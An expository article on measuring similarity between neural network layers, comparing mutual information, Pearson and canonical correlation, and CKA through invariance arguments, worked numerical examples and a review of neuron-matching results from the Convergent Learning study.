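# Mutual information and correlation as measures of similarity between neural network layers

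## What it means to compare two layers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list. These new numbers are the activations of the layer's units. A unit is one neuron or, in networks that slide small filters across an image, one filter's output channel. Training adjusts the weights that govern these steps, and nobody decides beforehand what a particular unit will respond to. People who want to know what a network has learned therefore look at activations, and very often they measure how similar the activations of one layer are to those of another, in the same network or a different one.

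Similarity between layers has no settled definition. Mutual information, correlation and canonical correlation can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of layers because each is unaffected by a different set of changes to a layer.

The reasons for comparing layers also vary. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues wanted to know whether networks of the same architecture learn similar things when training starts from different random weights, whether the layers of different architectures correspond, and how much the training data affects what networks learn. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), adds more practical uses, such as tracking how a network changes during training or checking how well a small network has picked up what a larger one learned. Comparing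 a layer with the network's input can also show how much of the input the layer keeps.

### A table of numbers and a random variable

Run *n* examples through a network and write down the activations of a layer with *p* units, one row per example and one column per unit. The result is an *n* × *p* matrix, *A*. A row is the layer's representation of one example, and a column holds one unit's activations over the whole dataset. A second layer with *q* units, run on the same examples in the same order, gives an *n* × *q* matrix *B*. (Convolutional layers produce a grid of values per channel, which researchers usually flatten into one long row.)

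Row *i* of *A* and row *i* of *B* belong to the same example, but the columns have no such correspondence. Klabunde and colleagues contrast this with the outputs of two classifiers, which can be compared directly because the third column, for example, stands for the same class in both networks. In a hidden layer, the order of the units is arbitrary and depends on the random initialization.

To use mutual information, we treat each layer as a random variable. If we draw an input *X* at random from a fixed distribution, the layer's activations are also random, and its matrix is a sample of *n* draws from this variable. In a deterministic network, one without internal noise, all of this randomness comes from the input. Changing the input distribution may change every quantity below, even though the network is the same. *A* and *B* will stand for both the matrices and the variables.

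### Entropy, mutual information and the two kinds of correlation

The entropy of a variable with a countable set of values is its average uncertainty in bits:

$$H(A)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(a)}$$

Bédard (2025) illustrates entropy in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. The entropy is 2 bits, so someone who reports the winners of many such races needs two binary digits per race on average. If the eight horses were evenly matched, they would need three.

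The same formula applied to pairs of values gives the joint entropy *H(A,B)*. The conditional entropy *H(B|A)* is the average uncertainty about *B* that remains after one learns *A*. By the chain rule, *H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A)*.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B)$$

The second form shows that mutual information is the same in both directions. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) illustrates mutual information with playing cards. The suit of a random card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of entropy, so colour and suit share 1 bit of mutual information. Learning that the card is a seven leaves all four suits as likely as before, as would learning any other rank, so rank and suit have zero mutual information.

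Pearson correlation applies to two single-valued variables, for instance the columns *a* and *b* of two units:

$$r(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Correlation measures how closely the points lie along a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one.

Chodrow describes mutual information as "something like a super-charged correlation coefficient". It is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas the correlation of two strongly dependent variables can be zero if the dependence isn't linear. In one case the two agree completely. For variables that are jointly Gaussian, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, give the conversion

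$$I=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$$

For two jointly Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.07 bits of mutual information (using base-2 logarithms), and a correlation of 0.9 to about 1.2 bits. The sign doesn't matter, so −0.9 also gives about 1.2 bits. Outside the Gaussian case, no such conversion exists. Correlation remains popular despite its limitations because, as Chodrow notes, it is fairly easy to estimate from data, while mutual information requires a good estimate of the whole joint distribution.

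Activations are real numbers, so measuring their entropy requires the continuous version, which can be negative and depends on the coordinates used. For example, doubling all of a unit's activations raises its continuous entropy by exactly one bit, although the unit is no more informative than before. Mutual information doesn't have this problem because it is the difference between *H(A)* and *H(A|B)*, which shift by the same amount.

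Canonical correlation extends Pearson's coefficient from single units to whole layers. Take a weighted sum of the units in *A* and a weighted sum of the units in *B*, and choose the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. That is the first canonical correlation. For the next one, repeat the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those already found:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\; r(Aw_i,\;Bv_i),\qquad Aw_i\perp Aw_j,\;\; Bv_i\perp Bv_j\;\;\text{for all } j<i$$

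The columns of both matrices have mean zero, so ⊥ means "uncorrelated with". If *A* is the narrower layer, the search yields *p* canonical correlations between 0 and 1, and researchers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares. When each layer has a single unit, the only canonical correlation is the absolute value of *r*.

### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose that *B* depends on the input *X* only through *A*, as when *A* is one layer and *B* the next. The data processing inequality then holds:

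$$I(X;A)\;\ge\; I(X;B)$$

The proof takes a few lines. Write *I(X;A|B)* for the information that *A* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *B*, that is, *H(X|B) − H(X|A,B)*. The information that *A* and *B* together give about *X* splits up in two ways, depending on which of them one learns first:

$$I(X;A,B)=I(X;B)+I(X;A\mid B)=I(X;A)+I(X;B\mid A)$$

Since *B* depends on *X* only through *A*, it gives no further information about *X* once *A* is known, and the last term, *I(X;B|A)*, is zero. The term *I(X;A|B)* cannot be negative. Therefore *I(X;A)* is at least as large as *I(X;B)*.

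In a plain stack of layers, information about the input therefore cannot increase with depth, although a connection that skips a layer breaks the chain for that layer. The inequality also implies that if *A* and *B* are layers of two deterministic networks that receive the same input *X*, their mutual information cannot exceed the information either one shares with *X*, because they are linked only through *X*.

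*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that if *A* determines *B* and *B* also determines *A*, the inequality holds in both directions, so *A* and *B* carry exactly the same information about *X*. An invertible map therefore leaves mutual information unchanged, however much it rearranges the activations.

### What a measure ignores

Two layers almost never have identical matrices, so a useful measure has to ignore some differences. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either layer leaves the score unchanged. Such a measure therefore cannot be used to distinguish a layer from its transformed copy, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. If a measure has too few invariances, its score falls because of differences that don't matter to researchers, and if it has too many, its score stays high despite differences that do.

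One can arrange the usual candidates as a ladder, on which each step permits more drastic changes.

The most basic transformation is permutation, which reorders the units. Almost everyone wants a similarity measure to be unaffected by it. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) gives the standard reason, that the order of the features should not affect the conclusions.

The next transformation is rotation, *AQ* with *QᵀQ* = *I*, a class that also includes reflections and permutations. It mixes the units but preserves every distance and angle between examples. Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring it because, if the initial weights have no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training runs. Ignoring uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive constant, is not very controversial either.

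The main disagreement is over whether a comparison should ignore invertible linear maps, which turn *A* into *AM* for any invertible matrix *M*. Such a map can stretch one direction a thousandfold and squash another. The argument for ignoring it is that the next layer can undo it. If that layer multiplies its input by weights *W*, replacing them with *M*⁻¹*W* leaves the output unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on classifiers. Applying the map and compensating for it changed the raw output scores by at most about 0.000015 and changed no predictions, but it substantially changed the cosine similarities between hidden states.

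Kornblith and colleagues object to measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, for two reasons. The practical one concerns wide layers. If two layers each have at least as many units as there are examples, and both matrices have full rank, some invertible linear map turns one exactly into the other, so these measures must give both the same score. The deeper reason is that training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, and networks trained from different starting points share those directions. A measure that ignores stretching discards this evidence of similarity.

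These arguments are largely compatible. Compensated linear maps don't change what a trained network computes, but they do change how it would continue to learn, so the right choice of invariance depends on which of the two one is studying. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) takes a similar position. It finds linear invariance the natural choice for work on identifiability (the study of how far a model's behaviour determines its internals) but expressly doesn't recommend it for every purpose. A measure that ignores only rotations, however, can score functionally equivalent representations as different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs generate families of such representations that are not, in general, rotations of one another.

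The broadest class contains all invertible maps, linear or not, including a table that assigns each activation vector an arbitrary, distinct new vector. By the equality case above, mutual information between whole layers does not change under any of these maps. Chodrow sees this independence from how a variable is written down as what makes information theory distinctive, and as the reason its quantities can be considered fundamental. But Kornblith and colleagues judge mutual information "not useful" for comparing layers, because in a network whose layers are all invertible, any two layers share the full entropy of the input, so every pair gets the same score.

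The table shows which changes do not affect each measure's score. It includes centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities between examples in one layer with those in the other.

| Measure | Permutation of units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, units paired by position | no | no | yes | no | no |
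| Pearson correlation, each unit paired with its best match | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mutual information between single units, best match | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| CKA (linear) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual information between whole layers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mutual information between single units does not change under any invertible transformation of one unit's values, but rotating a layer mixes its units and changes the score. Mutual information between whole layers stays the same under any invertible transformation of either layer, including a rotation.

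For jointly Gaussian layers, the measures in the last two rows can both be computed from the canonical correlations ρᵢ. Linear maps can turn the layers into pairs of canonical variables, each pair independent of the others, so the mutual information is the sum of −½ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²) over the pairs, where ρᵢ is the correlation within pair i. Real activations are often far from Gaussian (many units output exactly zero for a large share of inputs), and canonical correlations can then miss dependence that mutual information captures.

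### Three questions behind one word

Much of the disagreement over similarity measures comes from people asking different questions. Some want to know whether two layers carry the same information, others whether the layers arrange it similarly, and others whether a later computation can use it.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the question about content exact. Two layers carry the same information about the input if neither adds anything for someone who knows the other:

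$$I(X;A\mid B)=I(X;B\mid A)=0$$

Two layers can be compared by how they arrange examples, meaning which examples lie close together and along which directions they spread. CKA measures this arrangement directly, while canonical correlation measures it more loosely because it ignores stretching. Layers can also be compared by how useful their information is, which depends on what reads the layer. Researchers test this by training a decoder on the layer, and they quantify the result as usable information, the information that a stated family of decoders can extract. They also use stitching, in which they feed one network's layer through a small trained adapter into the remaining layers of another network and check whether accuracy holds up.

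Two layers can be similar in the information they carry, the way they arrange examples, or their usefulness for a task, without being similar in all three. Multiplying one unit's activations by 1,000 preserves the layer's information, and the next layer can compensate by dividing its weights on that unit by 1,000, but distances between examples now depend almost entirely on that unit. Encrypting each activation vector also preserves the information, since anyone with the key can recover it, but it destroys the arrangement, and a simple classifier reading the layer would do little better than guess. If two layers both record which digit an image shows but only one also records the slant of the handwriting, they carry different information but are equally useful for naming the digit.

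Almudévar and Ortega looked for such gaps in 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. They fitted maps from one layer to the other and measured how much of the variance the maps explained. Rotations explained the least, rotations with scaling explained more, and unrestricted linear maps with an added constant explained the most. This order was guaranteed because each family of maps contains the one before, but it shows how much the measured similarity depends on which maps are allowed. Where the maps explained nearly all the variance, stitched networks almost always kept more than 95% of their accuracy. However, stitching also often worked between layers that the maps matched poorly. It often worked better in one direction than in the other, as expected when one layer has discarded information that the other keeps.

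How similar two layers are in use can depend on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took encoders trained to sort images into 100 classes and compared the same layers on both that task and a broader one, which grouped the classes into 20. Similarity on the broader task was at least as high as on the original, apart from rare exceptions, which they attributed to noise in the fitting. Their models were all supervised image classifiers, and they stitched only networks of the same type, convolutional to convolutional or fully connected to fully connected. They leave open whether the pattern holds for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

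## A five-value example on which the measures disagree

Let a unit's activation *x* take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five equally common inputs, one value per input, so its entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. We compare this unit with three others that receive the same inputs. One outputs the cube of *x*, another outputs its square, and the third outputs the same five values scrambled across the inputs.

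| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cube | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Square | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Scramble | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Since *x* averages zero, the numerator of Pearson's coefficient is the sum of the products of paired values. For the cube, that is 16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16 = 34. The denominator is √10 × √130, about 36.1, so the correlation is 0.94. It is below 1 because the points lie on a curve. For the square, the products are −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8, and for the scramble they are −2, 0, 0, −2 and 4. Both sets add to zero, so both correlations are zero.

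Each of the three units *y* is a function of *x*, so *x* determines the pair and the joint entropy *H(x,y)* equals *H(x)*. The mutual information, *H(x) + H(y) − H(x,y)*, therefore reduces to *H(y)*. The cube and the scramble each have five equally likely values, so they share the full 2.32 bits with *x*. The square takes the values 4 and 1 with probability 2/5 each and 0 with probability 1/5, so it shares only 1.52 bits.

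| Unit compared with *x* | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Uncertainty left about *x* (bits) | Uncertainty left about the other unit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.94 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 0 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Scramble | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information gives the better answer for the square, because the square preserves the size of *x* on every input and loses only its sign. The correlation is zero, the same as for two unrelated units.

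The scramble is harder to judge. Its mutual information with *x* is as high as that of *x* with itself. In one sense this is right, because a lookup table with five entries recovers *x* from the scramble without error. But a straight line fitted from the scramble to *x* has slope zero, so a linear decoder can do no better than always guess the average. All 120 orderings of the five values share 2.32 bits with *x*, but their correlations with *x* range from −1 to 1, and six are exactly zero.

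### Why relabelling changes nothing

The same property is responsible for the good result on the square and the questionable one on the scramble. To see it, write mutual information as a single sum. Replacing each entropy in *H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)* by its definition and collecting the logarithms gives

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The sum runs over the pairs of values that occur. For *x* and its square there are five such pairs, each with probability 1/5. In four of them, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.2/(0.2 × 0.4) = 2.5, and its logarithm is 1.32 bits. For the pair (0, 0), the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 × 0.2) = 5, and its logarithm is 2.32 bits. The average over the five pairs is again 1.52 bits.

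This sum depends only on probabilities, with the values *a* and *b* serving as labels whose size and order don't matter. Suppose we apply an invertible map *g* to *B*. No two values merge, so *g(b)* occurs exactly when *b* does, which means *p(a, g(b)) = p(a,b)* and *p(g(b)) = p(b)*. Every term, and therefore the sum, stays the same. The same argument applies to *A*, so mutual information is invariant to any invertible map of either variable.

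For continuous variables, densities replace probabilities, and stretching the axis changes them. Kraskov and colleagues prove the invariance for smooth invertible maps. Stretching *A* multiplies both the joint density and the density of *A* by the same factor, the Jacobian determinant, which cancels in the ratio. The factor from stretching *B* cancels in the same way.

A measure with this property must detect nonlinear dependence, because bending the relation cannot lower its value as long as the map stays invertible. It must also score the scramble as a perfect match, because the scramble is an invertible map too. A measure can detect every kind of curve and still penalize scrambling only if it takes some account of which values lie close together.

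*A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) illustrates this with plots of a rising line, a falling line, a sine wave and a bell-shaped curve, which all have a mutual information of 1.90 bits. It also notes that such values are hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.8 means much the same thing everywhere, but mutual information has no fixed scale, because the most that two variables can share depends on their entropies. For instance, the square of *x* can share at most 1.52 bits with any unit. If another unit with five equally likely values shared 1.52 bits with *x*, about a third of its entropy would remain unexplained.

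The invariance holds for finished activations, but not necessarily for changes made before noise is added. Suppose the next layer receives *x* plus random noise of fixed size. Multiplying this sum by ten leaves the information unchanged, because the noise grows along with the signal. Multiplying *x* by ten before the noise is added moves the five values further apart relative to the noise. This usually makes them easier to tell apart, so it can increase the information that reaches the next layer.

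The arrangement of activations can therefore matter even in a theory based on mutual information. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) studies networks that sort inputs into categories using weakly noisy units. The information between the categories and a noise-free feature of the input does not change under any reversible transformation of that feature. The noisy activations carry slightly less information, and the loss depends on how finely they resolve each region of the feature space. To keep the loss small, the network must spread out its activations near the boundaries between categories, where a little noise can change the decision.

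### Zero information means independence

Two variables are independent if *p(a,b) = p(a)p(b)* for every pair of values. Every logarithm in the sum above is then log 1 = 0, so the mutual information is zero.

The converse needs one inequality. For any positive number *t*, ln *t* ≤ *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Setting *t* = *p(a)p(b)/p(a,b)* and summing over the pairs that occur gives

$$-I(A;B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{p(a,b)>0}\bigl(p(a)\,p(b)-p(a,b)\bigr)\;\le\;0$$

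The last step holds because the probabilities *p(a,b)* add up to 1, while the products *p(a)p(b)*, summed over only some of the pairs, add up to at most 1. Mutual information is therefore never negative. If it is zero, both inequalities are equalities. The first gives *p(a,b) = p(a)p(b)* for every pair that occurs, and the second gives *p(a)p(b) = 0* for all remaining pairs, whose joint probabilities are also zero. So the variables are independent.

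Zero correlation does not guarantee independence. If *x* and its square were independent, the pair (0, 4) would occur on 8% of inputs (0.2 × 0.4), but it never occurs. The correlation is still zero because the rising and falling halves of the parabola cancel.

### What symmetry hides

Mutual information is symmetric because swapping *A* and *B* leaves both *p(a,b)* and the product *p(a)p(b)* as they were. Either variable therefore tells as much about the other as it learns from it:

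$$H(x)-H(x\mid x^2)=H(x^2)-H(x^2\mid x)$$

Mutual information is 1.52 bits whether computed as 2.32 − 0.80 or as 1.52 − 0, but the remaining uncertainties differ. Someone who knows *x* can compute its square exactly. Someone who knows the square is certain of *x* only when it is zero, and otherwise has two equally likely candidates. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for four of the five inputs, or 0.80 bits on average. The score is the same whichever variable comes first, so it does not show that *x* determines its square but can't always be recovered from it.

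Dividing the mutual information by an entropy to get a score between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends on which entropy is used. It is 1, a perfect match, with the smaller entropy, 0.66 with the larger, and 0.79 with their average. The two conditional entropies, 0.80 and 0, are more informative than any of these ratios.

The same situation arises whenever a layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a map from a layer's input to its output always exists, since the layer itself is one. No exact reverse map exists if the layer has merged distinct inputs. They conclude that comparing representations by stitching requires an adapter in each direction, because one successful adapter shows only that one representation contains the information needed to produce the other. Their symmetric score is the lower of the two directional scores. In the five-value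 example, an adapter from *x* to its square can be perfect, while the best adapter in the other direction recovers *x* on 60% of inputs, because it is always right when the square is 0 and right half of the time otherwise.

The missing sign matters only for tasks that depend on it, such as telling whether *x* is positive.

### Two units that share their information

So far each layer has had one unit. When layers have two or more, comparing units one at a time can also give a different result from comparing whole layers.

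Let *u* and *v* be independent with mean zero and equal variance σ². One layer has the units (*u*, *v*) and another has (*u* + *v*, *u* − *v*). The sum has variance 2σ², and its covariance with *u* is σ², so

$$r(u,\,u+v)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sqrt2\,\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71$$

The other three pairs have correlations of the same size, but the correlation between *v* and *u* − *v* is negative. No unit in one layer has a counterpart in the other, and every possible matching is equally mediocre.

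Canonical correlation analysis can combine units before comparing them. Half the sum of *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* is *u*, and half their difference is *v*, so both canonical correlations are 1. A later layer can compensate for the change, as in the experiments of *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. To compute 3*u* + *v*, for instance, it can give the first layer's units weights of 3 and 1, or the second layer's units weights of 2 and 1. In this example the map from one layer to the other also preserves relative distances, because it is a rotation with a reflection, followed by a uniform stretch of √2, so CKA would also give a score of 1.

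Mutual information shows the same gap between units and layers. Suppose that *u* and *v* are coin flips with values −1 and 1. Then *u* + *v* is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The sum determines *u* when it is −2 or 2, but leaves both values of *u* equally likely when it is 0. So *u* and *u* + *v* share half a bit, as does every other pairing of units across the two layers. Matching each unit with a partner and adding the results gives 1 bit in total, but the whole layers share 2 bits, since each determines the other.

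The missing information is in combinations of units. On its own, *v* provides half a bit about *u* + *v*. For someone who already knows *u*, it provides a full bit, because it settles which of two equally likely sums has occurred. Comparing one pair of units at a time misses this second effect, whether the measure is correlation or mutual information. Replacing correlation with mutual information captures nonlinear relations between pairs of units, but not information that several units provide only jointly.

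### From canonical correlations to bits

Recall that for jointly Gaussian layers, mutual information follows from the canonical correlations:

$$I(A;B)=-\tfrac12\sum_i\log_2\!\left(1-\rho_i^2\right)$$

Huffmann and Mittelbach (2021), in *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors*, trace canonical correlation analysis to Hotelling and this formula to Gelfand and Yaglom. Their derivation uses the invariance proved above to replace the two layers with simpler ones that share the same information.

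First transform each layer so that its units have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. With Σ_A and Σ_B for the covariance matrices of the two layers, and Σ_AB for the covariances between them, what remains is the matrix

$$M=\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_B^{-1/2}$$

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, *M* = *UDVᵀ*, in which *U* and *V* are rotations (possibly with reflections) and *D* has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. After one layer is rotated by *Uᵀ* and the other by *Vᵀ*, each unit of *A* correlates with at most one unit of *B*. These correlations are the diagonal entries of *D*, and they are the canonical correlations ρᵢ.

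Up to this point, the argument assumes nothing about the distribution except that its covariance matrices are invertible. The last step requires the variables to be jointly Gaussian. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the pairs are independent of one another and their mutual information adds up to the sum above.

*Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) reaches the same formula through entropies. The continuous entropy of a Gaussian vector depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix. Subtracting the joint entropy from the two separate ones gives

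$$I(A;B)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_A\,\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of both layers taken together. After the transformations described above, the determinants in the numerator are 1 and the one in the denominator is the product of the terms 1 − ρᵢ². This version gives the mutual information without requiring the canonical correlations at all.

The formula also implies that, in the Gaussian case, keeping only the leading canonical directions gives the linear summaries of the two layers that share the most information. Cosmologists use this to compress measurements before inferring a model's parameters. *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) shows that if the data and the parameters are both Gaussian, choosing the summary by canonical correlation is equivalent to maximizing its mutual information with the parameters.

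### Equal averages, different amounts of information

Two pairs of layers can have the same mean canonical correlation but share considerably different amounts of information. For example, if all the layers are Gaussian with two units each, and the first pair has canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 while the second has 0.7 and 0.7, both means are 0.7. The first pair shares 1.20 + 0.21, or about 1.41 bits, and the second shares 0.49 + 0.49, or about 0.97 bits.

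The difference arises because mutual information grows increasingly fast as a correlation approaches 1. Raising a correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.28 bits, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.71. A strong match and a weaker one therefore carry more information than two moderate matches with the same average correlation. The mean of the squares ranks the two cases in the same order as mutual information, but its values are close, at 0.53 and 0.49.

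Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio over all possible pairs of activation vectors. For particular inputs, that logarithm may be much higher or lower than the average, and even negative. Huffmann and Mittelbach show that for Gaussian variables its variance equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations, when the logarithms are natural. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.5 bits, slightly more than the mutual information itself.

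### Outside the Gaussian case

The formula can be wrong in either direction when the variables are not Gaussian. For *x* and its square it gives 0 bits instead of 1.52, for *x* and the scramble 0 instead of 2.32, and for *x* and its cube 1.59 instead of 2.32. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error comes from assuming that the variables are Gaussian. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper on astronomical observations, constructs a case in which the true mutual information grows without limit while the correlation, and with it the estimate from canonical correlations, stays at zero. A noisy parabola behaves this way as the noise shrinks toward zero, if *x* is continuous and symmetric around zero.

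The formula can also give too high a value. Suppose two units are each on for half of the inputs and off for the rest, and their states match on 95% of inputs. Their correlation is 0.9, for which the Gaussian formula gives 1.20 bits. Their mutual information is actually 0.71 bits, and it could not exceed 1 bit, which is each unit's entropy.

Kraskov and colleagues had argued in an appendix to their paper that this could not happen, because the Gaussian value is a lower bound on the mutual information of any two variables with a given correlation. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, corrected the claim, and Grassberger was an author of both papers. They show that correlation implies no useful lower bound unless one also knows how each variable is distributed. This is because mutual information is invariant when one part of a variable's range is stretched,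 but the variable's correlation with another can change.

They suggest replacing each value by its rank, which makes the distribution of every variable uniform. The correlation between ranks, Spearman's coefficient, then gives a lower bound on mutual information. In the five-value example, ranking raises the correlation with the cube to 1, because cubing preserves order. The correlations with the square and the scramble remain zero, so the bound is also zero for both.

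### When a correlation reaches 1

As a canonical correlation approaches 1, its term in the Gaussian formula grows without limit. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 1.20 bits, 0.99 contributes 2.83, and 0.999 contributes 4.48. Each additional 9 in the correlation adds about 1.66 bits. At exactly 1, the information is infinite, because an exact copy of a continuous variable reveals infinitely many of its digits. *A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) states this infinite value for two Gaussian variables that are always equal.

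A single exactly shared direction can make mutual information and mean canonical correlation disagree about which of two pairs of layers is more similar. Suppose the first pair consists of Gaussian layers with 100 units each that have one direction exactly in common and are otherwise independent. Their mean canonical correlation is 0.01, and their mutual information is infinite. A second pair of Gaussian layers of the same size, with all 100 canonical correlations at 0.99, has a mean of 0.99 but mutual information of only about 283 bits.

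The mutual information between the layers (*u*, *v*) and (*u* + *v*, *u* − *v*) depends heavily on the distribution of the inputs. It is 2 bits if *u* and *v* are coin flips and infinite if they are Gaussian, although the map between the layers and both canonical correlations are the same. Two single units, one from each layer, have a correlation of 0.71 and share half a bit in either case. Infinite mutual information between whole layers is a practical concern in deterministic networks with continuous inputs, where it became central to a dispute over whether training compresses information.

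## Matching single neurons by correlation and by mutual information

Networks that share an architecture but start training from different random weights usually reach similar accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks also learn the same features. They paired the units of separately trained networks by correlation, then again by mutual information, which makes their work an early direct comparison of the two measures on real networks.

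Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers were modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. All four were about equally accurate, with correct first guesses for 58.65% to 58.84% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then recorded every unit's activations over the whole validation set. A unit in a convolutional layer has one activation value at each position in its grid (55 × 55 in conv1).

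### Pairing units by correlation

Conv1 has 96 units, so comparing this layer in two networks gives a 96 × 96 matrix of correlations, with a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second. Correlation suits this comparison because it ignores scale, and the most active units in a layer had average activations 10 to 100 times those of the least active.

Li and colleagues used the matrix to pair units in two ways. In semi-matching, they paired each unit of the first network with the unit of the second that it correlated with most, even if that unit was already in another pair. In one-to-one matching, they used every unit exactly once and chose the set of pairs with the highest total correlation.

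Semi-matching and one-to-one matching can pair the same units differently. Suppose unit *a* has correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 with units *p* and *q* of the other network, and unit *b* has correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Semi-matching pairs both *a* and *b* with *p*. One-to-one matching pairs *a* with *p* and *b* with *q*, because the correlations then total 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing. Unit *b* then appears to have a poor match, at 0.3, even though its correlation with *p* is 0.8.

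For most conv1 units the two methods chose the same partner. Semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. In deeper layers, far more units had no good partner:

| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues are not entirely consistent about conv5. At one point they say that conv1 and conv5 have the highest matches, but by this count conv5 does worse than conv2 and conv3. In their results, conv1 consistently matches best and conv4 worst.

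Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because networks use different numbers of units for the same subject. When they grouped units by correlation, for example, they found four units in one network and three in another that all responded to green objects, so a one-to-one matching has to pair one of the four with a unit outside the group.

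### Repeating the match with mutual information

Because correlation can miss some forms of dependence, Li and colleagues also filled the matrix with estimates of mutual information. For each pair of units, they took 60,000 random activation samples and sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of them. They added a bin for values up to 0.000001 because these units output zero for a large share of inputs. They then counted how often each combination of bins occurred to get the probabilities for the mutual information formula.

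With at most 21 bins per unit, the estimated mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, even for identical units. Without binning, exact copies of continuous variables would have infinite mutual information. Because percentiles depend only on the order of a unit's values, applying an increasing function to those values, such as the cube in the five-value example, barely changes the estimate.

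Matching neurons by mutual information instead of correlation left seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 unchanged, and Li and colleagues judged the overall results qualitatively the same. They concluded that correlation adequately measures the similarity between two neurons and that switching to mutual information would not change their findings.

The agreement is more notable because the two measures rank pairs on different scales. Mutual information depends on how often units are active, which correlation largely corrects for. Two on/off units that are each active on 1% of inputs and always agree have a correlation of 1, but they share only 0.08 bits of mutual information, the entire entropy of either unit. Two units that are each active half of the time and agree on two thirds of inputs also share 0.08 bits, but their correlation is 0.33. Ranking pairs by mutual information therefore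 favours units whose activity varies a lot, and so does a one-to-one matching that maximizes total mutual information.

### How far the agreement reaches

The conclusion is well supported for pairs of units whose activations scatter around a straight line. Li and colleagues plotted the joint activations of several pairs from conv1 and conv2, some with high and some with low correlation, and found the distributions simple. If the units were jointly Gaussian, the ranking of positively correlated pairs would be identical under both measures, by the conversion formula given earlier. Real activations are not Gaussian, but as long as a tighter scatter around a rising line means a closer relation, the same partner will usually have the highest score on both measures.

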